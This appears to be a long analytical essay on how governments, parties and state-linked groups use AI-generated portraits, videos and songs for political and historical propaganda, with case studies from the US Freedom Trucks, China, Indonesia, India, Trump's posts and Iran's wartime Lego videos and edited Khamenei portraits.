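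A short card has to leave most things out, but Jefferson's includes his deathbed question. Even if every statement on the cards about Huntington, Hopkins and Rush is accurate, a child who read the whole set could still conclude that the founders were mostly against slavery. Wulf pointed out that 40 percent of people in Virginia, Jefferson's own state, were enslaved. That impression seems to me a larger distortion than the false Adams quotation, and harder to correct, because there is no false sentence for a fact-checker to remove.

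Streit argues that America "has its blemishes" but is a great country, and that the anniversary was a chance to teach this. The White House told NPR that AI brings people, places and events to life and makes history engaging. This response addressed the use of the technology, but the historians had mainly complained about the content. At the time, the president was also criticising the Smithsonian museums for their exhibits on slavery.

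### Six trucks and an anniversary

PragerU and Hillsdale College, a conservative Christian college in Michigan, created exhibits for six articulated lorries called Freedom Trucks to mark the 250th anniversary of independence in 2026. The first opened on 21 January 2026 at a school in North Carolina, according to the Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS, 2026), a federal agency that gave the project $14 million. Reuters' *Trump's 'Freedom Trucks' celebrate US 250th anniversary with 'gift from God' message* (2026) reports that Freedom 250 added $10 million. The total comes to $4 million a truck, so taking talking portraits to the public is still expensive, even if AI has made them cheaper to produce.

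IMLS's grant record, *National Park Foundation*, shows that the grant first went to a nonprofit called America250 and then moved in December 2025 to the National Park Foundation, which owns Freedom 250. 404 Media's *I Visited the ‘Freedom Truck’ to Meet PragerU’s AI Slop Founders* describes a small notice near the floor inside one truck. The notice stated that neither PragerU nor Hillsdale had received federal funds, and also that a grant from IMLS had made the truck possible. Both statements could be true, but a visitor would struggle to tell whose exhibit it was. Senate Democrats asked the interior secretary in March why public money had gone to "a private entity that is unaccountable", and had received no answer by the end of June.

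The writer behind the Freedom Trucks is easier to identify than the one behind the museum. *What the Freedom Trucks don’t say about American history speaks volumes* (Snedeker, 2026) names Matthew Spalding of Hillsdale, who directed the 1776 Commission on patriotic education at the end of Trump's first term. In The Daily Signal's *Freedom 250 Mobile Museum Launches National Tour for America’s Semiquincentennial*, Spalding said openly that he wanted people to learn or relearn the history and "fall in love with their country again". The education secretary, Linda McMahon, had made a similar argument when she launched a coalition of conservative groups to promote civics, saying that young people are not proud to be Americans because "they don't know America" (Bader, 2026, *Taxpayer-Funded 250th Anniversary Group Pushes AI Slop to Whitewash US History*).

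An AI George Washington on a floor-to-ceiling screen tells visitors that their rights are "a gift from God, not a favor from kings or courts". Park, who taught American religious history for nearly twenty years, calls the AI's script "wholly imagined" in *The Freedom Trucks are the Creation Museum of American History* and notes that archives are full of Washington's real words.

At a House hearing, Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, answered part of this criticism by pointing out that the Declaration itself says men are "endowed by their Creator" with rights. He was right about the Declaration, so the idea in the AI Washington's speech is authentic to 1776. But the sentence is not Washington's, and in 2026 "courts" may sound like a remark about judges. Kate Carte, a historian at Southern Methodist University, raised a different objection, telling Reuters that the conflict between Britain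 and the colonies "really had nothing to do with religion", since Protestants on both sides believed they were acting on their faith. The White House did not respond directly when Reuters asked about religion in the exhibit. Its spokesman, Davis Ingle, said that 2026 would bring "a renewal of patriotism and national pride".

The trucks handle slavery much as the cards do. The Washington Post's *Trump-backed ‘Freedom Trucks’ tell a sanitized story of the country’s founding* (2026) summarizes the exhibit's argument as saying that slavery bears witness to American values because those values eventually ended it. Snedeker found no mention in the displays that Washington and Jefferson owned slaves. A wall of fifty heroes includes Frederick Douglass, Martin Luther King and Rosa Parks. Wheatley is also in the truck, but 404 Media's reporter saw more about her celebration of America than about how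 she came to America. Jacobs, an education blogger, quotes a journalist who found inspiring stories of enslaved people who overcame the odds, but none about the violence that most enslaved people endured. Jacobs dismisses the complaint and is sarcastic about the idea that a positive, patriotic story could be a scandal.

Alongside the talking portraits, visitors can see some Revolutionary artefacts from a collection linked to the broadcaster Glenn Beck. According to PragerU's *Freedom Trucks Mobile Museum*, the closing film presents American heroism and then "a new Golden Age", a phrase that Trump also uses for his own presidency. Beside the exit, a recording of Trump thanking PragerU for its help plays on a loop.

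IMLS (2026) announced that by 12 June the trucks had stopped at 64 places in 23 states and received more than 100,000 visitors, or about 1,600 a stop. One Massachusetts town cancelled its visit after residents objected. Others came because they already agreed with what the trucks presented, such as a mother in Wisconsin who told Park that her family "knew the answers already" from PragerU's documentaries and that it was good to see them reinforced.

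### China: from a user's clip to the party's newspaper

In the summer of 2025, as China prepared to mark eighty years since the end of the Second World War, a new kind of AI video spread on Chinese social media. In these videos, a Chinese soldier from that war comes face to face with a serviceman of today and takes comfort in hearing how powerful their country now is. Semafor's *Nationalist AI videos inundate Chinese social media* (2025) cites Weibo Watch, a newsletter on Chinese social media trends, which said the clips became "part of the state propaganda apparatus" once state-controlled outlets reposted and promoted them.

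On 17 September 2026, the official account of Baotou Daily, a city newspaper in Inner Mongolia, shared an AI video of a young soldier under the heading *AI小战士演绎如愿看泪目了* (包头日报, 2026), roughly "AI soldier acts out 'as you wished' and viewers are in tears". The post credits the video to an AI creator called "No. 8" and the text to People's Daily, the Communist Party's national newspaper. The post also quotes internet users' wish that the dead could see today's China, with its rivers and mountains safe.

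The video went through at least three stages. A creator made it, the party's main newspaper chose it and told viewers in a caption what to feel, and a local paper copied both the video and the caption. It is unclear from the post how the newspaper found No. 8 or whether anyone paid for the work. Unless evidence of a commission emerges, the video counts as private work with state promotion on the scale of state involvement.

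AI songs have followed a similar route. *Coding the red legacy* (2026), a Global Times article republished by the Chinese military's English-language website, profiles a volunteer group called Polaris Radio. The group rewrote the lyrics of a popular love song, "Cold Lonely Sandbank", replacing its solitary goose with revolutionaries holding torches aloft. Some members adapted the lyrics, while Liu Zhao, an architect, used AI for the arrangement, singing and video. The work took several days. The group has posted nearly 200 such pieces, and one video has reached almost 1.6 million views.

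Liu's choice of tune helps persuade listeners because those who already love the melody bring that affection to the new words. Similarly, Americans bring their respect for a face they know from banknotes to a talking portrait of it.

An association of people in China's AI industry has also turned this hobby into an event. Before Youth Day in May 2024, it taught students online how to make music with AI tools. More than 1,000 participants from over 100 universities produced about 120 songs about their country and their universities, which the association edited into a 115-minute concert. The association's founder, Ni Kaomeng, put the audience at more than 200,000. The association describes itself as a civil group, and Global Times mentions no state sponsor.

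Liu calls the songs a tribute and says that making them gave him a truer understanding of the revolutionary spirit, so it would be unfair to treat him as a hired propagandist. His sincerity is a large part of what makes the songs useful to the state. An architect staying up until eleven at night to work on his lyrics suggests that the feeling is real and widespread, while an official anthem shows only what officials want people to sing. State media can also wait to see which pieces move people before promoting any, and they are not blamed for the failures. Creators can see what kind of video People's Daily picks and make more of the same, though I know of no study that measures how many do. Chinese law punishes insults to heroes and martyrs, so creators with less reverent ideas have good reason to keep them to themselves.

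The Chinese state also produces its own AI depictions of history. On 22 October 2026 China Media Group, the national broadcaster, showed a gala for the 90th anniversary of the end of the Long March, the retreat of 1934–36 in which the Communist armies escaped destruction and Mao Zedong rose to lead the party. Xi Jinping had addressed a commemorative meeting in Beijing the same day. Two days later the broadcaster's Korean service ran a behind-the-scenes item, *대형 AI 모델로 역사 영상 재현* (China Media Group, 2026). According to its headline, a large AI model recreated historical footage for the show. Cameras recorded very little of the march, so AI gave the producers images they could not have found in an archive. The broadcaster was evidently proud of the method, but someone who later sees a short clip of these scenes outside the gala could mistake it for old film.

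### The past approves of the present

American and Chinese makers have both produced scenes in which someone from the past sees the present and likes it. In September 2026 Trump posted an AI video of himself showing George Washington around his new White House ballroom. In *Founding Fathers change their minds, lose their fingers in AI videos*, Rabey (2026) remarks that the revived founders' views on current events seem to match those of whoever made the video. The Chinese soldier also approves of the present. The education office in Daejeon, South Korea, used a gentler version of the idea when it depicted independence activists as students at a modern school, which suggests that the idea appeals to officials in a smaller democracy too.

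The scene works because it turns a political judgement into a personal reaction. A historian could argue either way about whether Washington would have admired the ballroom, based on what he wrote about republican simplicity and the dignity of his office. The video leaves out that argument and simply shows him walking round the room.

The Chinese format also depends on a leap in time. A soldier who goes straight from the 1940s to 2025 misses the civil war, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and the Cultural Revolution, and nobody in the scene has a reason to bring them up. Most of China's regular troops in the war against Japan fought for the Nationalist government. If the soldier was one of them, the friendly serviceman he meets belongs to the army that later defeated his own. According to Weibo Watch, the videos stress "collective victory" over memories of suffering. This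 differs from the older story of national humiliation but is compatible with it, since the victory means more to people who remember the humiliation.

### Could actors have done all this?

Governments and broadcasters invented dialogue for historical figures long before generative AI. Turkey's state broadcaster did this for years in a costume drama. In the United States, the oil company Shell sponsored the "Bicentennial Minutes", short history spots on television. They won an Emmy, though one critic called them "so insubstantial as to be almost meaningless". Cotlar, who was eight in 1976, told 404 Media that most of what he absorbed about the founding that year was "pretty schlocky".

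Even talking likenesses of historical figures predate generative AI. At the 1964 New York World's Fair, the state of Illinois sponsored a mechanical Abraham Lincoln, built by Walt Disney's company, that rose from its chair and gave a speech in an actor's voice. The speech combined passages from several of Lincoln's speeches in an order he had never used, so the sponsors could shape his message through selection alone.

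In the case of the American founders, AI has changed less than the outrage over it suggests. Nobody can mistake a talking oil painting for a recording from 1776. The early videos were also badly made, with mouths that moved almost independently of the faces, and 404 Media's reporter found the ones in the truck "remarkably boring". An actor in a wig could have delivered the slogan about facts and feelings just as well, and historians would have had the same complaint.

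The difference is greater for the twentieth century because people know what film from the 1930s and 1940s looks like, and a model can imitate its grain, flicker and faded greys. Directors have shot fake newsreels for decades, but they needed extras, uniforms and a budget, and someone from the cast or crew could later explain how it was done. Nobody took part in an AI scene of the Long March, so no Red Army veteran or film extra can explain how it was made.

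Actors can also refuse to say a line. A performer who has spent years playing Adams at a historic site would probably know that the line about feelings was wrong, and might tell the director. PragerU's process involved only the people who wanted the line and software that would read out whatever they typed.

A drama needs a producer who decides in advance to make it, so governments that wanted one had to commission it or pressure a broadcaster. Liu and his friends made their tribute in a few evenings. A state that can choose among thousands of finished tributes has less need to make its own, and it can truthfully say that the people made them.

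## How do parties and leaders use AI to win support?

In 2024 Golkar, one of Indonesia's largest parties, used AI to combine a memorial to the former president Suharto with a campaign appeal. On 7 January, five weeks before national elections, its deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted a three-minute video in which an AI likeness of Suharto, who died in 2008, urged people to vote for Golkar. The party had served as Suharto's electoral machine for most of his 32 years in power.

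### What the dead president said

The AI likeness of Suharto wears a batik shirt and a black cap and speaks with his Javanese accent. *Etika Penggunaan Artificial Intelligence dalam Iklan Politik* (Subadi, 2024) prints the whole speech. The likeness asks viewers to elect Golkar legislators who can continue Suharto's dream of a prosperous Indonesia. It takes credit for toll roads, dams and thousands of primary schools, calls for stable food prices, and wants the state food agency to fight the "mafia" that hoards rice. It also calls for modern schools for AI and cybersecurity, a goal that is hard to trace to anything the real Suharto believed.

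His government did build the schools, more than 61,000 in the 1970s, but the speech misleads mainly by what it leaves out. Suharto rose to power during an anti-communist purge in 1965–66 that historians estimate killed between 200,000 and 800,000 people, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. His government jailed and killed opponents, and he resigned in 1998 amid riots and an economic crisis. In the video, he hands his work on to Presidents Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono and Joko Widodo, which skips the three presidents who came directly after him and the protests that forced him out.

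Aksa disclosed in his post that he had used AI to remind people how important their votes were, according to the translation in DailyAI's *Indonesian dictator resurrected by AI for election propaganda* (2024). The notice was in the text of the post, so anyone who saved and forwarded the video would leave it behind. Few Indonesians would have needed the notice to know that the video was fake. Anton Pratama, a retired officer who grew up under Suharto, told CNN he feared that Suharto and his ideology were becoming popular again, not that Suharto might still be alive. The video received more than 4.7 million views on X alone, Chen reports in *AI ‘resurrects’ long dead dictator in murky new era of deepfake electioneering*.

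Subadi sorted 305 comments from four platforms, counted 134 as negative, 131 as neutral and 40 as positive, and concluded that social media users disapproved. The counts support this conclusion less well than they seem to, because the neutral group includes comments that back a presidential candidate. One comment that thanks Suharto and predicts that his son-in-law Prabowo will carry on his ideals is given as an example of both a neutral and a positive response. If many of the neutral comments were like it, positive comments could have outnumbered negative ones. Responses also differed considerably by platform, with 65 of 100 comments negative on X but only 27 of 100 on Facebook. *Countenancing Disinformation* (Priyono, 2024) also reports mixed responses, including protests about ethics, prayers for Suharto and praise of his leadership.

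Most of the critics in Subadi's sample objected to using a dead man at all. One wrote that it was better not to dig people up from their graves. The objection is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a video of a much-loved democratic leader, and it doesn't address the video's omission of the purge.

### How the video helped Prabowo

The son-in-law in that comment was Prabowo Subianto, the defence minister and front-runner for the presidency. He had been a general under Suharto, and his marriage to one of Suharto's daughters had ended. Golkar had no presidential candidate of its own and backed him. Futurism called the video a de facto endorsement of Prabowo, although the likeness only asks people to vote for Golkar's legislators and never mentions him.

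The script also helped Prabowo by praising two later presidents with ties to his campaign. Joko Widodo's son, Gibran Rakabuming Raka, was Prabowo's running mate, and Yudhoyono's party belonged to his coalition. Prabowo's record in Suharto's army was among his greatest weaknesses, so he stood to gain if voters came to remember Suharto's rule as a time of roads and schools.

Prabowo won in the first round with more than half the vote. He had been far ahead in the polls, so the result does not show that the video persuaded anyone. Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) have survey evidence on that question.

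It is less clear whose campaign the video belonged to. BenarNews cites an Indonesian report that it was created by Golkar, which was part of the governing coalition, while Subadi treats it as an advertisement for Aksa's own run for parliament. Neither account suggests that a ministry paid for it.

### The general as a cartoon

Prabowo's own campaign used AI to soften his image. In two earlier failed bids for the presidency, he had presented himself as a fiery nationalist. For the 2024 election, the campaign presented him, at 72, as "gemoy", Indonesian slang for cute and cuddly. Reuters' *Generative AI faces major test in election* (2024) describes a chubby-cheeked, doe-eyed cartoon of him, made with the image generator Midjourney, that appeared on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers. Social media posts showed the cartoon making finger hearts and cradling his cat, Bobby. TikTok posts tagged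 with Prabowo's name had about 19 billion views.

Some researchers call such pictures soft fakes, meaning obviously artificial portrayals that flatter their subject. The cartoon of Prabowo makes no claim that a fact-checker could test, but it can give voters something pleasant to think about instead of his record. The army dismissed him in 1998 over the abduction of pro-democracy activists. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, contrasted his "cuddly grandpa" image with the allegations of human rights abuse.

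Fika Juliana Putri, a 19-year-old shopkeeper in Jakarta, told Reuters that she would vote for Prabowo mainly because he was gemoy (cute). She is one voter, but about half of Indonesia's 205 million voters were under 40 in 2024, which means they were about 13 or younger when Suharto fell. People that young had few memories of Prabowo as a general, while older voters could compare the cartoon with what they remembered.

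The campaign was less straightforward about a television commercial that showed AI-generated children. Indonesian rules bar children from political advertising. Watchdog groups complained, and The Jakarta Post (2023) reported in November that Prabowo's team said the characters were AI-generated. A spokesman for his party said he could understand if some people had mistaken the children for real ones. The ban protects real children from exploitation, and using synthetic children arguably respects that purpose. But if the ban is also meant to stop politicians from using children's appeal, the commercial defeated that purpose.

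RSIS (2024), a Singapore research school, observed that the election commission did little to regulate AI during the campaign. The lawyer Gugum Ridho Putra, one of the critics of the Suharto video, had already brought a case to the Constitutional Court in 2023 that covered AI-altered images of candidates, and he won in part. Since 2 January 2025, candidates' campaign photographs have had to be recent originals without excessive AI editing. The court reasoned that altered portraits misinform voters and make it harder for them to choose well. It declined to extend the rule to voices or to require labels, and because the rule covers only candidates' own pictures, it would not prevent another AI video of Suharto.

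### Blessings, greetings and dances in India

In India, AI recreations of dead leaders have been used to promote their political heirs. In January 2024, a likeness of M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared on a screen at a book launch and praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, who was then chief minister himself. The next month, a rival party released a speech in the cloned voice of its own dead leader, J. Jayalalithaa, asking people to support her successor. Stalin benefited from his father's praise and, as his son and political heir, was also one of the people best placed to consent to the likeness. Family consent offers some protection when a ministry wants to use a dead soldier's likeness, but very little when the family is running for office.

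Campaigns also cloned living politicians. In June 2024, around the time the national election results came out, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 37 people in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai for *Generative Propaganda* (2025), including political consultants, influencers, advertisers, journalists and fact-checkers. Campaign teams had ordered religious greetings in candidates' voices and had dubbed candidates' speeches into languages they did not speak. Daepp and colleagues call these auth fakes, meaning realistic portrayals that the person shown has authorised and in which the use of AI is not apparent.

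An AI-dubbed speech can accurately translate everything a politician said and still give the false impression that the politician speaks the language fluently. That impression has some political value in India, which has 22 officially recognised languages, because a leader who seems to speak a region's language seems to belong there. Similarly, an AI-generated greeting suggests that the candidate took the trouble to record it. Neither is a serious lie, and dubbing may help voters understand a speech they could not otherwise follow. Labelling dubbed speeches as AI-generated would keep that benefit and remove most of the false impression.

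Prime Minister Narendra Modi appeared mostly in soft fakes. Daepp and colleagues describe songs, images and videos in which influencers gave him religious iconography or exaggerated muscles, and one video in which his likeness replaced a dancing rapper. Modi reposted the dance video in May 2024 and said he had enjoyed watching himself. By reposting it, he made someone else's joke part of his own communications at no cost to him, and he came across as a good sport.

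Police in Kolkata, by contrast, opened an inquiry into a similar dancing video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and an opponent of Modi. Whether each video was treated as a compliment or a possible crime depended on the leader and the local police.

### Why the creators let the AI show

In the 2024 elections, the Indian creators whom Daepp and colleagues interviewed often made their use of AI obvious, whereas many researchers had expected a flood of convincing fakes. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant, said his team had deliberately made an image of a candidate more "cartoony" so that viewers would know it wasn't real. People who already understood the message, he said, "do not care whether the image is real". A halo around a politician conveys how supporters should feel about him equally well in a painting or a photograph.

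Content that was obviously AI-generated was also safer for the people who made it. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who founded an AI company, stopped making political content for a time after a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal and Modi spoke out against deepfakes. He later joined other technologists in an ethical pledge and put visible watermarks on his work. An influencer said an arrest had made him more careful about facts. Balram Vishwakarma, who had turned a popular Instagram page into a marketing business, said clients would stop hiring him if they caught him doing something shady.

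The same fears may explain why the makers of the greetings and dubbed speeches could hide their use of AI. A candidate who has ordered a clone of his own voice is unlikely to sue over it. His permission therefore protected the makers, as a cartoonish style did elsewhere, although the voters who heard the clone had not agreed to its use.

These accounts are plausible, but they come from people with a reason to sound responsible. A consultant who had secretly made a fake of an opponent would be unlikely to tell researchers from Microsoft and several universities. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why some professionals chose to be open than of how many did.

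People who were open about using AI in a picture were not always open about the campaign behind it. Another influencer told Daepp and colleagues that workers used ChatGPT to vary the captions on political posts, because fact-checkers would otherwise notice the repetition and tell people that the posts were "a sponsored thing". A viewer might know that an image of Modi was artificial and still wrongly believe that hundreds of ordinary admirers had decided to share it. Consultants also used AI to tailor videos to viewers' caste and occupation.

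### The American president's feed

In the United States, President Donald Trump has become the main distributor of AI images that flatter him. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, counted 36 AI posts on his Truth Social account between his inauguration in January 2025 and late October. Of these, 21 promoted Trump or his administration, 12 attacked opponents and three supported his positions on issues. A Financial Times analysis republished in The Irish Times (2026) found at least 75 more between January and late May 2026, though its method probably missed some.

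According to monthly figures quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Has Averaged a Whopping 19 Truth Social Posts a Day* (2026), Trump published 57 of the 75 AI posts in the first three weeks of May and eight in April, which leaves ten for January to March. The two counts used different methods, but they suggest that he published about four AI posts a month through 2025 and the first four months of 2026, followed by a sudden jump in May.

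He kept up nearly the same pace afterwards. On 26 July he posted more than 40 AI images within hours, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 'insane' AI image posting spree alarms onlookers* (2026). *Trump, 80, Slips Into AI Fantasy in 37-Post Spree* (Forster, 2026) describes another such day on 6 September. Both outlets are openly hostile to Trump, as their headlines suggest, but anyone can check the number of posts on his public account.

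The images show Trump as holy, victorious or in historic company. In May 2025 he posted a picture of himself as pope, days before the conclave to choose Francis's successor. In April 2026 he posted one that showed him as Jesus. He deleted it after Christians objected, and said he had thought it showed him as a doctor. AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* describes an image of him on horseback beside George Washington, and Raw Story's *Trump poses with George Washington in unhinged posting spree* (2026) reports a set of images from August in which he poses with Washington. Washington appears in these pictures only as Trump's companion, whereas in the Founders Museum he and his contemporaries talk about the country.

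Todd Belt, who directs a political management programme at George Washington University, told AFP that Trump faced inflation and an unpopular war with Iran, and was flooding people with images that made him look "large and in charge". That would explain the timing, though the images may not be working. Trump's polls were poor in September, and another batch of images in November led critics to call again for his removal from office (Rosciglione, 2026, *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment Over His AI Slop Fantasy*). The images may mainly please people who already support him. They may also help him without winning anyone over, because journalists who write about a picture of him with George Washington have less time to cover food prices.

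Government departments have made or shared AI images of their own. PolitiFact found at least 14 posts involving AI on the White House's X account by October 2025. Index on Censorship's *Memes* (2025) collects several official examples from that year:

- In April the White House posted Trump and Vice President JD Vance as strongmen in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, with a quotation from Vance about deportations.
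- In June the Department of Homeland Security posted alligators in immigration officers' caps outside a prison, to promote a detention centre in Florida.
- In July the White House altered a picture of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, to show him crying over immigration raids.
- In August the Department of Labor posted a muscular white worker on an artificially aged poster, with the caption "We need YOU to help unleash the Golden Age of America".

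Index on Censorship compares the Labor Department's poster to Soviet and Nazi propaganda. The caption more closely resembles the American army's "I Want YOU" recruiting poster of 1917, so the department could defend the style as a national tradition, but its use of Trump's own slogan is harder to defend.

Officials have mostly defended such images as jokes. Trump said that someone else had made the picture of him as pope and that Catholics had loved it. In January 2026 the White House posted a realistic altered photograph that showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, in tears after her arrest. The homeland security secretary's account had already posted the original, according to the Associated Press (2026). Kaelan Dorr, the White House's deputy communications director, replied to critics that the "memes will continue". The White House's picture of Trump with a lightsaber can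 fairly be called a joke, but the arrest photograph can't, because viewers who had not seen the original had no way to recognize a joke.

### When the office campaigns

It matters whether an image of a leader comes from a party, a candidate or the state, even if the image is the same. Parties and candidates are trying to win votes and aren't expected to be balanced, while a government department has duties to everyone, including people who voted for someone else.

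The most familiar objection to a ministry using AI images to promote a party or leader is that it spends public money. Taxpayers, unlike campaign donors, cannot choose whether to contribute. AI reduces the spending but makes it harder to police, because an image costs almost nothing and leaves no large bill for an auditor to find. However, the staff who write the captions still draw public salaries, and the ministry built its audience at public expense.

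Official authority probably helps leaders more than the money does. The White House account had 2.9 million followers on X, according to PolitiFact. Some follow it because they like the president, but others want to know what their government is doing. The Labor Department's poster came with a link to its apprenticeship programme, so a young person looking for training would see the president's slogan in a place where no opposition candidate can advertise.

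In the case that produced the rule on photographs, Gugum also asked Indonesia's Constitutional Court to stop presidents, ministers and other officials from campaigning for close relatives. This ban would have applied to Joko Widodo and his son. The judges refused, according to the court's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 166/PUU-XXI/2023* (2025). They held that officials keep their own political rights and may campaign as long as they take unpaid leave, do not use the facilities that come with their posts, and do not misuse their authority or state resources.

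These conditions are easier to apply to a rally than to a minister's likeness. Reporters can see whether a minister arrived at a rally in an official car, and the ministry can record the day as leave. But Prabowo's campaign could show his cartoon on billboards and phones all day while he worked as defence minister, without him taking leave.

Trump's Truth Social account raises a different difficulty, because he uses it for government announcements, attacks on rivals and pictures of himself. The Constitution bars him from another presidential term, so in 2026 he was promoting himself as sitting president and, with elections to Congress in November, his party. The picture of him as pope appeared on his personal account and then on the White House's, which made it an official publication. The video of Modi dancing is also hard to classify as private or official, because a private user made it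 and the prime minister then adopted it.

American candidates who do not control the executive branch have also used flattering AI-generated videos of themselves. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who ran for governor of New Jersey in 2025, released a television advertisement showing him as a shirtless boxer fighting Trump. In 2026 Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, reposted a video of himself as Batman, which the former Florida governor Jeb Bush called perhaps the best political advertisement of the year. Both men could look as heroic as the president does in such videos, but without his office they had to find their own audience.

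## How do governments at war use AI images and video?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel opened a war on Iran with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and wounded his son Mojtaba. Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March, but Israel said that he was a target too, and he could not safely appear in public. His government had put down nationwide protests earlier that year, before he took over, so it needed signs that Iranians would follow a leader they could not see. It also wanted foreigners to turn against the war. AI images helped with both aims, although in several cases nobody has shown that the government made them.

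### Lego figures for an American audience

The best-known videos of the war featured toy characters. In one AI animation in the style of the Lego films, an Iranian commander raps at Donald Trump, who falls into a bullseye made of the "Epstein files", the American investigative records on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The makers knew American politics well. McNeil (2026), in *AI-savvy pro-Iran groups troll America with Lego Movie-style propaganda videos*, lists their references to the bruising on Trump's hand, quarrels among his supporters and the defence secretary's contentious confirmation hearing.

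A Tehran group called Explosive Media produced Lego cartoons aimed at foreigners. RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a study by a Canadian government unit that monitors foreign information operations, traces the group to June 2025, when it posted one-minute videos in Farsi about that month's twelve-day war with Israel. Those videos had human presenters and few viewers. On 7 March 2026 the group switched to English and Lego figures. RRM Canada estimates that at least 83 million users saw one of the new videos that month, and that the true number was probably about 200 million. But it uses "users" and "views" interchangeably for the lower figure, so fewer people may have seen the videos.

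Only about 4 million of those views came from accounts located in Iran or Russia. With the internet in Iran severely restricted, English-language cartoons could do little for the government's legitimacy there, so they served mainly to win sympathy abroad. Neil Lavie-Driver, an AI researcher at the University of Cambridge, told McNeil that Iran hoped to spread enough discontent with the war to make the West give in.

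A video from 29 March draws on history by showing Iranian missiles with dedications to Native Americans, to the prisoners abused at Abu Ghraib and to the passengers of Iran Air Flight 655, which an American warship shot down in 1988. While Turkey's "Red Apple" film linked Erdoğan to past national victories, this video links Iran to other people's grievances, so viewers who care nothing for the Islamic Republic may still find someone in it to sympathise with. The protesters whom the Iranian government had suppressed a few months earlier would not fit among the victims it commemorates.

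It is unclear how many people the videos persuaded. Nicholas Cull, a historian of propaganda, argues in Gateway Journalism Review's *War propaganda in the Age of AI* that they kept certain topics in public discussion, including the claim that Israel directs American policy and the mistaken bombing of a girls' school. Some Americans used the imagery at protests against Trump, but they already opposed him.

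Jessica Brandt, who directed the American intelligence centre on foreign influence until 2025, calls the videos trolling and says they deceive nobody. She is right that no viewer could mistake a plastic Trump for the real one, but viewers could still be wrong about who was addressing them.

### Who was behind the toys?

Explosive Media says it is independent, but a spokesperson told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer", according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. In a late November interview with CGTN, a Chinese state channel, a member who calls himself "Explosive Man" again denied that the government runs the group. Gooya News' *پشت پرده کلیپ‌های لگویی جنگ* (2026) reports that he named music sales and licensing as sources of income, and claimed that a member of the American armed forces gives the group part of his monthly pay. The claim about the donor would be effective propaganda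 whether or not it is true.

RRM Canada bases its case for a link to the state largely on one presenter, who appeared in more than twenty of the group's Farsi videos. A man who strongly resembles him worked on Saeed Jalili's social media team during Jalili's failed 2024 presidential campaign. Instagram listed that man as a collaborator on a Lego video, and in June 2025 he appeared on Jalili's Telegram account, telling people to follow him at Explosive Media. Jalili is the supreme leader's representative on Iran's Supreme National Security Council.

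This is fairly good evidence that Jalili's circle knew the group and helped it find an audience, but it doesn't show that Jalili ordered or paid for any of the Lego videos. The study opens with the claim that it has "directly linked" the operation to the Iranian state, but later concludes only that a link to Jalili is likely.

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, a human rights group that works on video evidence, told McNeil that anyone in Iran with enough bandwidth to generate and upload such videos during the restrictions must be cooperating with the government "officially or unofficially". RTÉ similarly reasons that the authorities would have closed the group down if they had disliked it. These arguments establish that the group has permission, which matters in wartime Iran, but it may still decide for itself what its videos say. The British channel GB News nonetheless told its TikTok viewers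 that the clip came from "Iran state TV".

Iranian state media reposted some of the videos, so they count at least as private work promoted by the state. Any that the government bought would count as commissions, but it is unclear whether its purchases included the Lego videos.

Iranian embassies and consulates were easier to identify because they posted under their own names. One consulate shared an AI clip in which creatures inside Trump's brain slam a button marked "lie", according to *Iran’s Plastic Propaganda Coup*, from the Middle East Institute at NUS. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, found that about 150 official Iranian accounts drew some 900 million views in the first 50 days of the war, according to Gateway Journalism Review. That total includes views of posts made without AI.

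### A ruler in edited photographs

Within days of Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment, an X account in his name displayed a portrait that Iranian media also published widely. NDTV's *Mojtaba Khamenei's Profile Photo Flagged As AI-Generated Amid Injury Reports* reports that Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, examined the portrait. Google's detection tool found SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's AI software adds to the pixels of pictures it generates or edits. Sardarizadeh then cropped the portrait, searched the web for matches and found what appears to be the original, a photograph of Khamenei at a pro-government rally several years earlier. Someone had used AI to remove the background and the people around him.

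The watermark showed only that Google's software had altered or generated the picture, not who had used the software. Comparison with the older photograph revealed that the rally had disappeared from the picture.

The face probably came from a real photograph, so this portrait involved less invention than the smiles that South Korean companies gave to dead activists. It misled people mainly about time, by making a man who had stood in a crowd years ago seem to have recently posed for an official portrait.

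The same thing happened twice more. In July a new picture of Khamenei circulated in Iranian media, and CBC's *Fact check* (2026) found that someone had edited or generated it with Google's AI. Two months later, Spain's public broadcaster examined another official portrait and judged that it was also made with AI (Díaz-Merry, *La nueva foto oficial del líder supremo de Irán también está creada*, 2026).

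The government had understandable reasons to avoid a fresh photograph. iFeng's *穆杰塔巴以纸板人的方式出席哈梅内伊葬礼？* (2026) quotes the supreme leader's representative in India as saying that Mojtaba Khamenei wanted to meet people but the security services would not let him. It also cites an NBC report, based on three people with knowledge of the matter, that he had burns to his face and body and a leg wound that needed several operations. A new picture might have helped an enemy find him or shown Iranians how badly hurt he was. An old picture labelled with its date would have been honest, but would have reminded people that there was no new one.

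An edited portrait in a government office can give people a face to attach their loyalty to, but it can't show that Mojtaba Khamenei is alive and in charge. Once journalists had found the watermark, the portraits drew attention to his absence, and official slips made this worse. Euronews' *Mystery deepens over Mojtaba Khamenei's condition after Iran unveils ‘martyr’ mural* reports that in April a mural near the city of Kashan showed him among Iran's dead leaders, and that Tasnim, a news agency tied to the Revolutionary Guards, called him the "martyred leader" in a post that officials later described as an error.

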